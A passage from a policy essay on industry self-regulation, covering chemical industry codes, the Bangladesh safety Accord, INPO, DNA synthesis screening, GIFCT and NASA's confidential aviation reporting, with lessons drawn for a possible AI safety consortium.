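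### Which companies joined and how fast they improved

King and Lenox tested this with emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies were in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how little of each a plant may spill before it must take emergency action. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. A simple total in pounds would have been misleading, because the reports cover both methanol and phosgene, a gas once used as a weapon. For each year and each narrow line of business, King and Lenox then estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit. A plant's score was the difference between its actual emissions and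 that estimate.

The companies that belonged in 1990 were larger than the rest, better known and more concentrated in chemicals. King and Lenox measured how well known a company was by asking business students which names they recognized. Members also polluted more, because they tended to work in dirtier lines of business and because their plants emitted more than others of similar size in the same line. Both patterns fit Lenox's distinction between leaders and laggards.

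King and Lenox found no sign by 1996 that cleaner members were leaving, as one might expect once dirty ones had devalued membership. They also found no sign of a rush of dirty companies to join.

Between 1990 and 1996 members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. Companies with old plants or difficult processes may have been more likely to join, and would have improved slowly anyway. King and Lenox allowed for each company's size, line of business and current emissions, but there may have been other differences that they couldn't measure. So they also compared each company only with itself, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between companies but relies on those that joined or left during the period. Companies still improved more slowly as members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. At the company level, the range of likely values runs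 from a marked slowdown to an improvement too small to matter.

King and Lenox also compared emissions before and after the program began. After 1989, non-members' emissions fell about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members' emissions fell at much the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped mainly by drawing critics' attention to companies outside it. But members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, or already made the least expensive cuts. The industry as a whole reduced its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction even if membership had done nothing to cause it.

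In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticized these methods. Few companies joined or left, so comparing each company with itself relies on those few. The two researchers also distrusted the production figures that King and Lenox had used to estimate plant size in earlier years, because plants reported changes in output inconsistently. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

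Gamper-Rabindran and Finger answered the objection by looking for factors that would push a company into the program without directly affecting emissions at the plant being studied. If local regulators force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less because it already has to do some of the work. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. By using only this kind of variation in membership, economists can separate the effect of belonging from the effect of being the sort of company that belongs. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used the fact that some companies had joined the trade association before the program existed, presumably for its lobbying and other services.

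An early version of their study covered 2,735 plants. Before the correction, membership was associated with about 20 percent more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. After it, the difference fell to 3 to 5 percent and was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so much of the apparent harm came from which companies had joined.

The version they published in 2013 covered more plants, 3,278, and its result was worse for the program. Between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, so this equaled losing about four years of progress.

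The size of that estimate should be treated with caution. In the draft, the likely effect on pollution per employee ranged from a 2 percent fall to a 12 percent rise, and the published figure for the same measure, 15.1 percent, is above that range. The method also assumes that Dow doesn't apply what it learns in New Jersey to its plant in Louisiana. If it does, the method would make membership look better than it was, so this flaw wouldn't explain an increase in pollution.

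Neither pair of researchers found that membership generally made companies cut pollution faster. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also looked for a core of plants that cut pollution while others made little effort, as Segerson and Dawson's theory predicts. They found a significant reduction at only about 1 percent of members' plants. A core of large companies may have sustained the program, but not by cutting toxic emissions on a scale the data can show.

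### Why accidents may have been different

The same two economists reached a much more favorable conclusion about accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by 69.3 percent, counting only accidents that killed at least one person or put three in the hospital.

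This estimate is less certain than it sounds. In their slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report that members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.6 a year per 100 plants against 1.1. They get the reduction by calculating that members would have had 4.3 without the program, almost four times the rate at other plants. The data include only 304 accidents, and the result is significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than researchers usually prefer. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the program, they found a fall of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still be a worthwhile reduction of roughly 30 percent.

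Their explanation for the contrast with pollution is persuasive. Preventing accidents lowers a company's insurance and liability costs, and managers can do much of it by paying closer attention. To cut emissions, a company often has to buy new equipment or redesign a process, and it may gain little if the law doesn't restrict the chemical. In the compliance condition, v was higher and c was lower for accidents than for pollution. Members therefore needed less enforcement, and an annual report signed by the chief executive and some pressure from other executives at regional meetings may have been enough.

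Even this benefit may have faded. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar method to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents. They suggest that the program had worked only in its early years, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

Relations with outsiders changed more consistently. Nash reports that researchers studying 16 mid-sized members found very uneven commitment inside the plants. Some managers called the program a whole new way of thinking, while others had only written down what they already did. But nearly all the companies had involved employees more in community relations, and many interviewees thought this was the program's whole purpose. Their answers support Barnett and King's guess that Responsible Care protected the industry's share prices through outreach.

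### What the certificates certify

Campaigners did not find members very open. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an advocacy group, called 192 members' plants and asked nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. Li and colleagues report that 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered every question. The group repeated the survey in 1998 and found that only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the required information.

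By then the association had introduced a voluntary review, in which managers from other chemical companies and someone from the local community visited a member company. The reviewers asked whether the company had, for example, a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could see it. About half the members had gone through a review by July 2000.

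Meanwhile, the law was making Responsible Care redundant. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that government rules covered only 13 percent of the program's original activities in 1988 but 75 percent by 2002. Some companies had begun to distance themselves from the program. Researchers were also putting pressure on the association. Terry Yosie, who ran the program, said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the association was taking Lenox's work and other criticism seriously. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business article that a federal report had credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the program.

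In 2002 the association replaced the old codes with a single management system and decided that independent auditors must certify every member. The auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants. Members had to obtain their first certificates between 2005 and the end of 2007 and have had to renew them every three years since.

If the lack of inspection had been the main problem, members should have started to improve faster than other companies after 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), which covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions, although a preliminary 2013 draft of the paper had found lower emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members and non-members among 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant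 effect on accidents.

Both studies could have missed a small benefit, and new laws may have left less for certification to add. But the main reason for the result is probably that auditors certify only that a company has a system for setting goals and working toward them. The program still sets no limit on a plant's emissions, so a company can pass the audit without reducing them. In the compliance condition, an auditor increases p, the chance that somebody finds a breach, only for conduct that the rules forbid.

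Responsible Care has nevertheless lasted. More than 150 companies took part in 2023, about as many as in 1996, according to 3E's *American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program*. 3E also reports that members' injury rates and some of their emissions fell. Without figures for similar companies outside the program, these declines, like the large reductions of the early 1990s, don't show that the program caused them.

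### Expulsion and the threat of lost business

Certification might have done more if companies had feared expulsion. The best available test of whether that fear changes who joins is Lenox and Nash's comparison of four programs: Responsible Care and the codes of the American chemical distributors, the forest and paper companies, and the textile makers. The programs with a history of expulsions did not attract dirtier companies. According to Lenox, dirtier companies were more likely to join at least one of the four, while cleaner companies were more likely to join another.

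The codes Nash describes varied widely in their sanctions. The foresters and the distributors used expulsion, Responsible Care relied on revealing poor performance to other members, and the textile makers had hardly any sanctions.

The chemical distributors, who buy from manufacturers and deliver to customers, were the strictest about outside checks. In 1992 their association suspended several companies for missing a self-assessment deadline, though all later complied and rejoined. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside reviewer. After making on-site audits compulsory in 1998, it expelled nine more that would not let the auditors in.

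The distributors' association removed these 12 companies for refusing to be checked, so it did not have to prove that any of them had polluted too much. This may be the most practical way for a voluntary body to use expulsion, since a company with something to hide has to show the auditors its records or leave. By April 2000 the auditors had visited more than 120 distributors and told only three to fix their systems and be audited again. Either the remaining members were in good order or the audit was easy to pass. Like the manufacturers' reviewers, these auditors looked mainly at whether procedures existed.

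The distributors' association was stricter than the manufacturers' at least partly because the two were in different positions. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check how distributors handled their chemicals, and a distributor that failed could lose its supplier. All 16 manufacturers in the study that Nash describes had begun to audit their distributors, and a handful had stopped using those that fell short. Distributors were tired of facing a different audit from every manufacturer, and many wanted a single one that all would accept. Membership in good standing was therefore very valuable to them.

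Responsible Care thus put more pressure on its members' trading partners than on the members. Nash calls this "lead industry regulation", in which large companies with a reputation to protect set the rules for the businesses that depend on them. She points to Ford and General Motors, which told their main suppliers in 1999 to obtain an international environmental certificate. Ford doubted that Responsible Care's own review was good enough and wanted an independent audit.

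This complicates the lesson from the four programs. The distributors' code combined expulsion with compulsory audits and trading partners who cared about the result, and any of these might have deterred the worst companies. Members of the textile trade association could choose whether to adopt its code. About a third did, mostly suppliers of brands with their own codes, such as Gap and Levi's. Lenox and Nash's result fits the idea that credible expulsion keeps laggards out, but four cases are too few to separate the effect of expulsion from these other influences.

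### A penalty by contract

Trading partners can create a stronger penalty by putting their promises in a contract that somebody else can enforce. Clothing brands did this after the collapse of Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories near Dhaka, Bangladesh, killed more than 1,100 people on April 24, 2013. Auditors working for foreign buyers had visited factories in the building, but their audits did not cover whether the structure was sound. The certificates that chemical companies already held also did not cover the danger itself.

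The following month, a group of brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. More than 200 brands eventually joined. For five years, each brand had to make its suppliers accept inspections by independent engineers and carry out the repairs they ordered. It also had to stop buying from factories that refused and agree to commercial terms that made the repairs affordable. The Accord published its inspection reports and the repair plan for each factory.

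If a union thought a brand was breaking its promises, it could complain to a committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives. If that failed, it could take the brand to arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the decision. This penalty is the S in the compliance condition, and a brand couldn't avoid it by walking out because it had committed itself for five years. A chemical company, by contrast, could resign from its association at any time. Ordinary contract law was enough to create the penalty, so the brands needed no new statute.

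By the autumn of 2014, the engineers had finished their first inspections of about 1,100 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards, such as overloaded floors, bad wiring and unsafe fire exits. When the first agreement ended in May 2018, the Accord covered more than 1,600 factories and reported that about 85 percent of the hazards from the initial inspections had been fixed. The repairs had taken much longer than planned, and fewer than 200 factories had completed all of them. The remaining work included some of the most expensive items, such as fire alarms and sprinklers.

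The two union federations used the arbitration clause twice, bringing cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague in 2016. The brands' names remain confidential. The federations argued that the brands had neither made suppliers finish repairs on time nor helped make the work affordable. The arbitrators decided in 2017 that they could hear the cases, and both brands then settled. One agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million was for repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 was for a union fund to support workers.

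That is about $13,000 per factory, a small sum for a global brand. But the unions had shown that they could bring a brand before a tribunal, and every other signatory could now expect the same.

Walmart, Gap and several other North American retailers refused to sign the Accord and in July 2013 set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. Walmart and Gap had objected to the Accord's legal liability. Like the Accord, the Alliance inspected factories, published results and told its members to stop buying from factories that would not make repairs. Its members had obligations to the Alliance and to one another, but no union could take them to arbitration over an unsafe factory.

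The non-binding scheme, the Alliance, did at least as well as the Accord on repairs alone. When the Alliance closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its roughly 700 factories had completed 93 percent of the required repairs. The Accord, which covered more than twice as many factories, was close to 90 percent at the time.

Each body compiled its own figures, which don't show what either would have achieved alone. Many factories supplied brands in both, so a repair that the Accord ordered could also count toward the Alliance's total. The two used much the same engineering standards. The Alliance might have been less demanding without the binding Accord beside it, because its members knew that journalists and unions would compare them with the Accord's signatories.

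Another, simpler explanation is that both schemes threatened factory owners with the same penalty, the loss of foreign customers. The Alliance cut off more than 170 factories. The arbitration clause put pressure on the brands, so it probably mattered most when a brand was tempted to be lenient with a cheap supplier or leave the supplier to pay for repairs alone. Repair totals for hundreds of factories are poor evidence about those cases.

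The Accord outlasted the Alliance, which closed as planned after five years. Many of the Accord's brands signed a second binding agreement in 2018 and an international one in 2021, which later extended to Pakistan. The Accord's contract was enforceable against brands but gave it no right to operate in Bangladesh. Factory owners and the government there objected to foreign brands and unions running the inspections, and after a long court case a local council of factory owners, brands and unions took them over in 2020.

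It also bound only the brands that chose to sign. Penalties that companies can't escape after signing give them a reason to stay out, as Walmart and Gap did. The Rana Plaza collapse made refusal embarrassing for many other brands, and the unions and campaigners pressing them to sign were already organized.

A company that catches a rival breaking an industry agreement may say nothing, because it might want the same leniency one day. The Accord gave the right to sue to unions that represented the factory workers. If the brands had made their promises only to one another, it's hard to see who would have brought the two cases.

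## Who joins, who stays out and what leaving costs

A voluntary body that tightens its rules risks losing large companies, as the Accord lost Walmart and Gap. Loosening the rules keeps members but also lets in companies that want credit for membership without doing the work.

Under the staying condition, v + B ≥ c, a voluntary body loses any member whose cost of complying (c) exceeds the value of its membership (B) plus its own share of the averted loss (v). That cost is usually highest for the companies that most need to change their conduct, so strict rules tend to drive them away.

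Suppose again, with invented numbers, that an industry has ten equal firms. Following the rules costs a firm 10 and averts a loss of 30 across the industry, of which the firm's own share is 3. Stricter or looser rules change all three figures in proportion, so a firm stays if B, the value of membership to it, is at least 70 percent of what the rules cost it. Membership is worth 12 to each of five established firms, 8 to each of three smaller ones and 2 to each of two newcomers.

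| Cost of the rules to each member | Firms that stay | Loss averted by each | Total loss averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| 10 | 8 | 30 | 240 |
| 14 | 5 | 42 | 210 |

The strictest rules prevent less harm than moderately strict ones because three firms leave. The moderate rules look best, but they still don't cover the newcomers, which is a serious gap if those are the most dangerous firms. Adding up the losses can also mislead. Someone who wants to buy the DNA of a dangerous virus needs only one supplier that will sell it, so broad membership matters much more for that kind of danger than the table suggests.

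American law requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA. Industry bodies without such a requirement have to make membership worth having.

### Reactor start-ups

Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO even though it is demanding, partly because a utility that left could lose its insurance from NEIL. But dozens of newer companies want to build small or unconventional reactors, and most of them have no plant to insure.

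In April 2026 Camacho contacted the nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors. Only one, Natura Resources, was in INPO's program for reactor suppliers, which is separate from full membership. Oklo hoped to join the supplier program that year. Three others said they might work with INPO, two replied without answering the question, and two did not reply. The pilot program aimed to have reactors sustaining a chain reaction by July 4, so a company could be running a reactor before any INPO inspection.

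Money is part of the reason. Scott Morris, a consultant who used to work for the NRC, said that these businesses question any expense that does not directly add to their profits. Newcomers have never seen INPO make a plant run better, so they tend to regard it as more red tape. They also doubt that INPO's methods, which it developed on large conventional reactors, will suit theirs. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. Meanwhile, he said, Aalo would keep using best practices from INPO and other sources.

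If Aalo can already use INPO's practices, membership has to offer it something more. INPO usually argues that an accident at any plant would hurt the whole industry. That gives the utilities a good reason to want start-ups as members, but it gives a start-up less reason to join, because the utilities own nearly all the reactors that a public backlash could close.

INPO has better arguments. Jeff Place, its executive vice president, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so avoiding one saves money. Many start-ups plan to run their own reactors and will need trained operators. INPO's *New Nuclear*, a page addressed to these companies, describes INPO's accreditation program as the only independent one that the NRC recognizes as meeting the NRC's training requirements. Insurers also consider INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover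 a reactor and what to charge. To answer the complaint about fit, INPO has invited newcomers onto an advisory committee that influences how it works with new plants.

These benefits become more valuable as a company gets closer to running a plant. In July 2026, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as a member, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). It had started building its first plant in Wyoming that April, and it plans to apply for an operating license by March 2028. TerraPower was already in the supplier program, and one company is limited evidence, but its timing suggests that some of the pilot companies have stayed out because they are at an early stage rather than because they are hostile to INPO. The worrying period is before they need accredited operators or ordinary insurance, when they may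 be testing reactors with the least experience and the least reason to let INPO in.

### Companies that make DNA to order

A laboratory that needs a gene can send the sequence to a supplier and receive the DNA in the mail. In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA this way for delivery to a London apartment, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts. Three years later, five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its members compare orders with the sequences of dangerous pathogens. If an order matches, they check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA.

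IGSC's founding companies announced in *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* that they had about 80 percent of the world's capacity. The consortium has since grown to 36 companies, and *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* puts their share of the global market at about 80 percent. Both figures are rough and they measure slightly different things, but they suggest that adding about 30 companies has not reduced the share of the market outside the consortium.

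NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, infers that about one order in five probably goes unscreened. The true figure could be lower, because any supplier can follow the consortium's protocol without joining. It could also be higher, because applicants had to show that they could screen, but as of 2022 the consortium did not require them to pass another test after joining, according to EBRC.

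Screening puts members at a disadvantage on price and speed. It costs about $15 an order, according to respondents cited in *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*, largely because someone with a doctorate has to interpret the matches. About 5 percent of orders are flagged, and resolving a flag can take several hours, according to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*. A supplier that skips this work can charge less and deliver sooner. It can also claim to screen, because there is no agreed way to check the claim, as *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* points out.

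The disadvantage grows as DNA gets cheaper. The respondents said that the cost of screening had stayed flat while the cost of synthesis fell. As a hypothetical example, a $15 screening cost would take up 5 percent of the price of a $300 order, but 15 percent if the price fell to $100.

Most of the established members interviewed for *Screening State of Play* said the cost was noticeable, but many thought it reasonable compared with the consequences of making something dangerous. Seven passed on to customers at least some of the cost of screening or of import and export procedures. These companies had all chosen to join, however, so we can infer little from their tolerance about the suppliers that didn't.

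The US government has started using its own spending to close the gap. A White House policy of November 5, 2026, requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders, and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will test suppliers and their software by trying to get dangerous orders past them. A buyer that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

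This policy, which takes full effect in October 2027, raises both the chance of catching a breach and the penalty for it, which the consortium had left low. NIST's tests make a breach easier to catch, and the threat of losing every federally funded customer increases the penalty, much as manufacturers' demands did for the chemical distributors.

A supplier that sells only to private customers has nothing to lose under the policy, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* observes. A later administration could also revise the policy. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law covering every supplier. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole market, and in June 2026 GEN's *Open Letter*, from researchers, technologists and former White House officials, called for mandatory screening.

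The best way to measure a consortium's breadth is debatable. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim for more than 80 percent of companies to screen by 2030, rather than companies with 80 percent of the market. Counting companies is better, because a malicious buyer can go to the smallest supplier as easily as the largest. They also want enough secrecy that such a buyer can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. A public list of members brings careful suppliers more business, but it also lets a malicious buyer see which ones to avoid.

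### Platforms that share terrorist material's fingerprints

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) asks much less of its members. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017, and it had 39 members at the end of 2025, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026).

Its main service is a shared database of hashes. A hash is a string of numbers, calculated from an image or video, that identifies the file but can't be used to rebuild it. When one platform finds a video of an attack, it can add the hash to the database. Another platform can then check new uploads against the database and send any match to a human reviewer. The platforms don't have to exchange the video or any information about their users. By the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of roughly 408,000 distinct items.

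To join, a platform must

- publicly prohibit terrorist or violent extremist activity,
- handle users' reports and appeals,
- show an interest in technical tools against such material,
- publish regular figures on what it removes,
- commit itself publicly to human rights,
- support civil society groups that oppose extremism.

The six conditions don't require a platform to remove a particular amount of terrorist material or to remove it within a particular time. Members also decide for themselves what to do about a match. This means c is low in the staying condition, and GIFCT lowers it further by helping applicants write the policies they lack. The conditions do have some effect on applicants. In 2025, three platforms working with GIFCT published their first transparency reports, and six made a public commitment to human rights.

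In return, members get the database, warnings and advice during attacks, research, and a credential to show to governments and users. GIFCT activated its procedure for attacks 14 times in 2025. TikTok (2025) described its new membership as recognition of years of effort, including an active role in GIFCT's working groups. So TikTok, a large platform, was already contributing and getting some of the benefits before it joined.

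Loose rules did not keep every large platform in GIFCT. In August 2024 the Khaleej Times carried a report that other members were concerned about posts by Hamas on X, formerly Twitter, and thought X's presence on the board was hurting GIFCT's credibility. This is the laggard problem that Lenox described in the chemical industry, except that the alleged laggard was a founder and board member. In 2025 X ended its membership to focus on its own safety work, according to GIFCT.

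GIFCT easily survived X's departure in 2025. A record seven platforms joined that year, including TikTok, Snap, Roblox and Anthropic. The three remaining founders kept their board seats, and the members elected Discord and Twitch to join them for 2026. But only members can use GIFCT's hash database, so X lost access to the others' hashes, and the others can no longer count on X for new ones. Nobody appears to have measured whether terrorist material became easier to find on X or elsewhere as a result.

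GIFCT also made membership dues compulsory in 2025. There is no evidence that this drove X away, but a company that already runs its own moderation has less reason to pay for a shared service. X could replace most of what it lost by leaving, and GIFCT had no inspections or contract that could keep it in.

### What makes membership worth keeping

A safety body that publishes everything makes outsiders safer but gives them less reason to join. If it withholds a warning, an outsider may have an accident that hurts everyone. It is probably most sensible to publish the rules and any urgent warnings, and to reserve for members the services that take staff and money to provide, such as inspections, training and detailed data.

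Five benefits have done most to hold members or attract them, and an AI body could offer some much sooner than others.

- Useful data is the easiest. AI companies could exchange signs of misuse, such as the methods people use to get past a model's safeguards, much as platforms exchange hashes. The data would be worth most to smaller developers, which see fewer attacks themselves. The largest would give more than they got, and X's departure suggests that data alone won't keep them.
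- Access to customers is probably the strongest benefit that doesn't need a new law. Government departments, banks and hospitals could refuse to buy AI services from a developer that has not passed the body's tests. This would put little pressure on a developer that earns its money from advertising or gives its models away.
- Standing with regulators depends on the regulator. The NRC accepts INPO's accreditation of training programs, so a utility gets something it would otherwise have to arrange with the government. An AI body could offer the same only if a government agreed to accept its tests.
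- Legal protection also has to come from outside, because only a government can shield what members tell one another from lawsuits or antitrust claims.
- Insurance has the best record and is the furthest off. The legal requirement that Trout wants would cover catastrophes, which ordinary policies tend to exclude, and would bar a developer from meeting it through an insurer that it alone owns. Such an insurer would bring none of the peer pressure that NEIL does.

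An AI body could therefore start by offering its members data and customers. With those benefits, companies that sell to large organizations would accept moderate rules. The benefits would not be enough to make a leading developer hold back a model for months while its rivals released theirs, because the delay could easily cost it more than membership is worth.

### Developers outside the boundary

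Some developers release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with suitable computers can then download the model, run it privately and alter it. The developer can't watch the downloaded copies for misuse, add safeguards to them or withdraw them, as it could if it had kept the weights private. Expelling or fining the company wouldn't bring those copies back.

Many membership benefits are therefore worth less to a developer of open models. A warning about a new way to bypass safeguards is of limited use to a company that can't update its users' copies. Some rules would also be harder for it to follow, and it could not obey a rule to withdraw a dangerous model once released. A body that wrote its rules around the practices of closed developers would in effect exclude open ones. It could instead apply most of its requirements before release, when both kinds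 of developer still control their models, and test open models with their safeguards removed, since some users will remove them.

DNA suppliers face a similar problem with benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory. The new American policy requires these machines to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. A manufacturer can build that lock into a physical machine, but the approach works poorly for open models because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to ignore it. Copies of the weights also cost almost nothing to make and share.

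An AI safety consortium may be able to work with foreign developers. INPO, an American body, works through various programs with plants in seven countries, including China, according to Nuclear News. But unlike those plants, AI developers compete across borders, and governments may forbid their companies to share what they know about dangerous capabilities. An AI body could probably agree on some common tests with foreign developers well before it could inspect them.

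Access to a large market is another way to bring in foreign companies. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules on who may sell synthetic DNA could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. A foreign AI company that sells to American hospitals or banks would face the same pressure. One that posts its weights online makes no sale that a purchasing rule could block. Foreign developers that release open weights are therefore the hardest to bring in, and a body that can't reach them may still have to plan for what their models can do.

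Rules that apply to outsiders are also open to the charge that they protect the companies already inside, and the charge has some basis. A large DNA supplier can absorb the cost of screening more easily than a small one, and IGSC gives votes only to companies that earn more than $5 million a year from gene synthesis. GIFCT's remaining founders have guaranteed seats on its board, while the other members share two elected ones. Large suppliers that endorse a law binding their cheaper rivals may sincerely want fewer dangerous orders filled, but they would also gain commercially. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, among the problems that screening policy has to solve.

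AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that uniform screening standards can prevent capture. Several screening tools are free, so a small supplier doesn't have to build its own, and a common standard stops careless companies from undercutting careful ones. This argument is convincing about the cost of software but less so about the cost of staff, who still have to spend hours deciding whether a flagged customer is legitimate. A shared service for those reviews, or a subsidy for small suppliers, would address more of the concern about capture.

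The federal purchasing policy guards better against incumbents because it requires suppliers to pass NIST's tests but not to join IGSC, so a newcomer never has to ask its competitors for admission. An AI body could likewise let any developer, member or not, take its tests at a modest price, and have people with no stake in a member company judge the results. It could also exempt developers whose models are far from dangerous capabilities. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have yet to settle who else may belong to SAFA. If they alone decide which rivals qualify, they will struggle to answer the charge and may face antitrust problems too.

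## Confidential reporting in aviation and cybersecurity

A safety body can share data only if its members report it. The most useful reports are often about members' own mistakes, but pilots and banks are usually safer fixing a mistake without reporting it. A pilot who admits flying at the wrong altitude risks suspension. A bank that explains how thieves got into its network gives regulators, lawyers and rivals something to use against it, while most of the benefit goes to other banks.

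People can die when a safety warning doesn't reach other companies. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood their clearance and narrowly missed a mountain ridge in Virginia. They told their company, but there was no way to pass the warning to other airlines, according to NASA (2021). Six weeks later, a TWA crew made much the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

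### How NASA handles a pilot's mistake

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting program in 1975, but it was asking pilots to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend them. It soon asked NASA to collect the reports instead, because NASA was a research organization with no power to regulate or punish, according to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976. It acts as a custodian, a trusted third party that receives reports, removes identifying details and passes on the lessons.

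An airline captain misreads a chart and climbs above the altitude assigned by air traffic control. No other aircraft is close, so this is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. To report it, she fills in a form with her name and address on a strip at the top and her account below. Mechanics, flight attendants, controllers and drone operators can also file reports, but airline crews wrote 53 percent of them in figures from NASA (2021). Pilots in general aviation, which includes most private flying, wrote another 21 percent, and air traffic controllers wrote 4 percent.

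Two analysts, both experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read her report within five working days. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, they then combine it with any other reports of the same event and may phone her if something is unclear. They remove her name, her airline and any flight details that could reveal either. NASA stamps the strip with the date, mails it back to her and keeps no copy. Once the analysts have finished, they destroy the original report, so NASA cannot give the captain's name to anyone who later demands it.

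The strip is her receipt, and she may need it. Under the rules in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA will not fine her or suspend her license for the mistake if

- she did not do it deliberately,
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that she was unqualified to fly,
- the FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years,
- she can prove that she sent NASA a report within ten days.

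The FAA may still find that she broke the rules, and it can act on anything it learns from other sources, such as radar or a controller's complaint. It has promised only not to ask NASA for the report or use it against her.

The waiver gives a pilot a selfish reason to file. To use invented numbers, if the FAA has a 1 in 20 chance of hearing about her mistake from someone else, and a suspension would cost her $20,000 in pay, filing is worth $1,000 to her. If the FAA had no other way to catch her, the waiver would be worth nothing. NASA's system therefore gets some of its reports because the FAA can punish pilots, but this works only if the FAA never sees the reports. The ten-day limit on filing also helps, because a pilot often has to decide before she knows whether anyone noticed her mistake.

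The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA forwards these reports with the reporter's name attached, sending those about crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and those about accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). This may discourage a few people from reporting, but the loss is probably small because investigators will examine an accident anyway. The public would also be unlikely to tolerate a scheme that hid the names of people who had caused deaths. The same errors cause far more near misses than crashes, so NASA can learn about most of them from the protected reports.

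If a captain reports a misleading chart, NASA can alert whoever can correct it. In 2023, for example, it pointed out that two charts showed different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a navigation beacon. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and gave a date for the correction. After another alert, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to repaint and move a large X that marked pavement closed to aircraft. Less urgent lessons go into a public database and a monthly newsletter, which readers opened about 740,000 times in 2023.

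NASA has no authority to require fixes for the problems reported to it. By the end of 2023, it had received about 2.07 million reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or roughly one alert for every 280 reports.

Monthly reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System rose from about 400 in the early days to more than 8,800 in 2023. This shows that people in aviation still trust the system, and the FAA states that NASA has never breached confidentiality. Traffic has also grown, and airlines can now forward copies of reports from their internal programs, so the increase does not show that flying became more dangerous or that each pilot became 20 times as willing to report.

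### Pooled flight data and the 80 percent target

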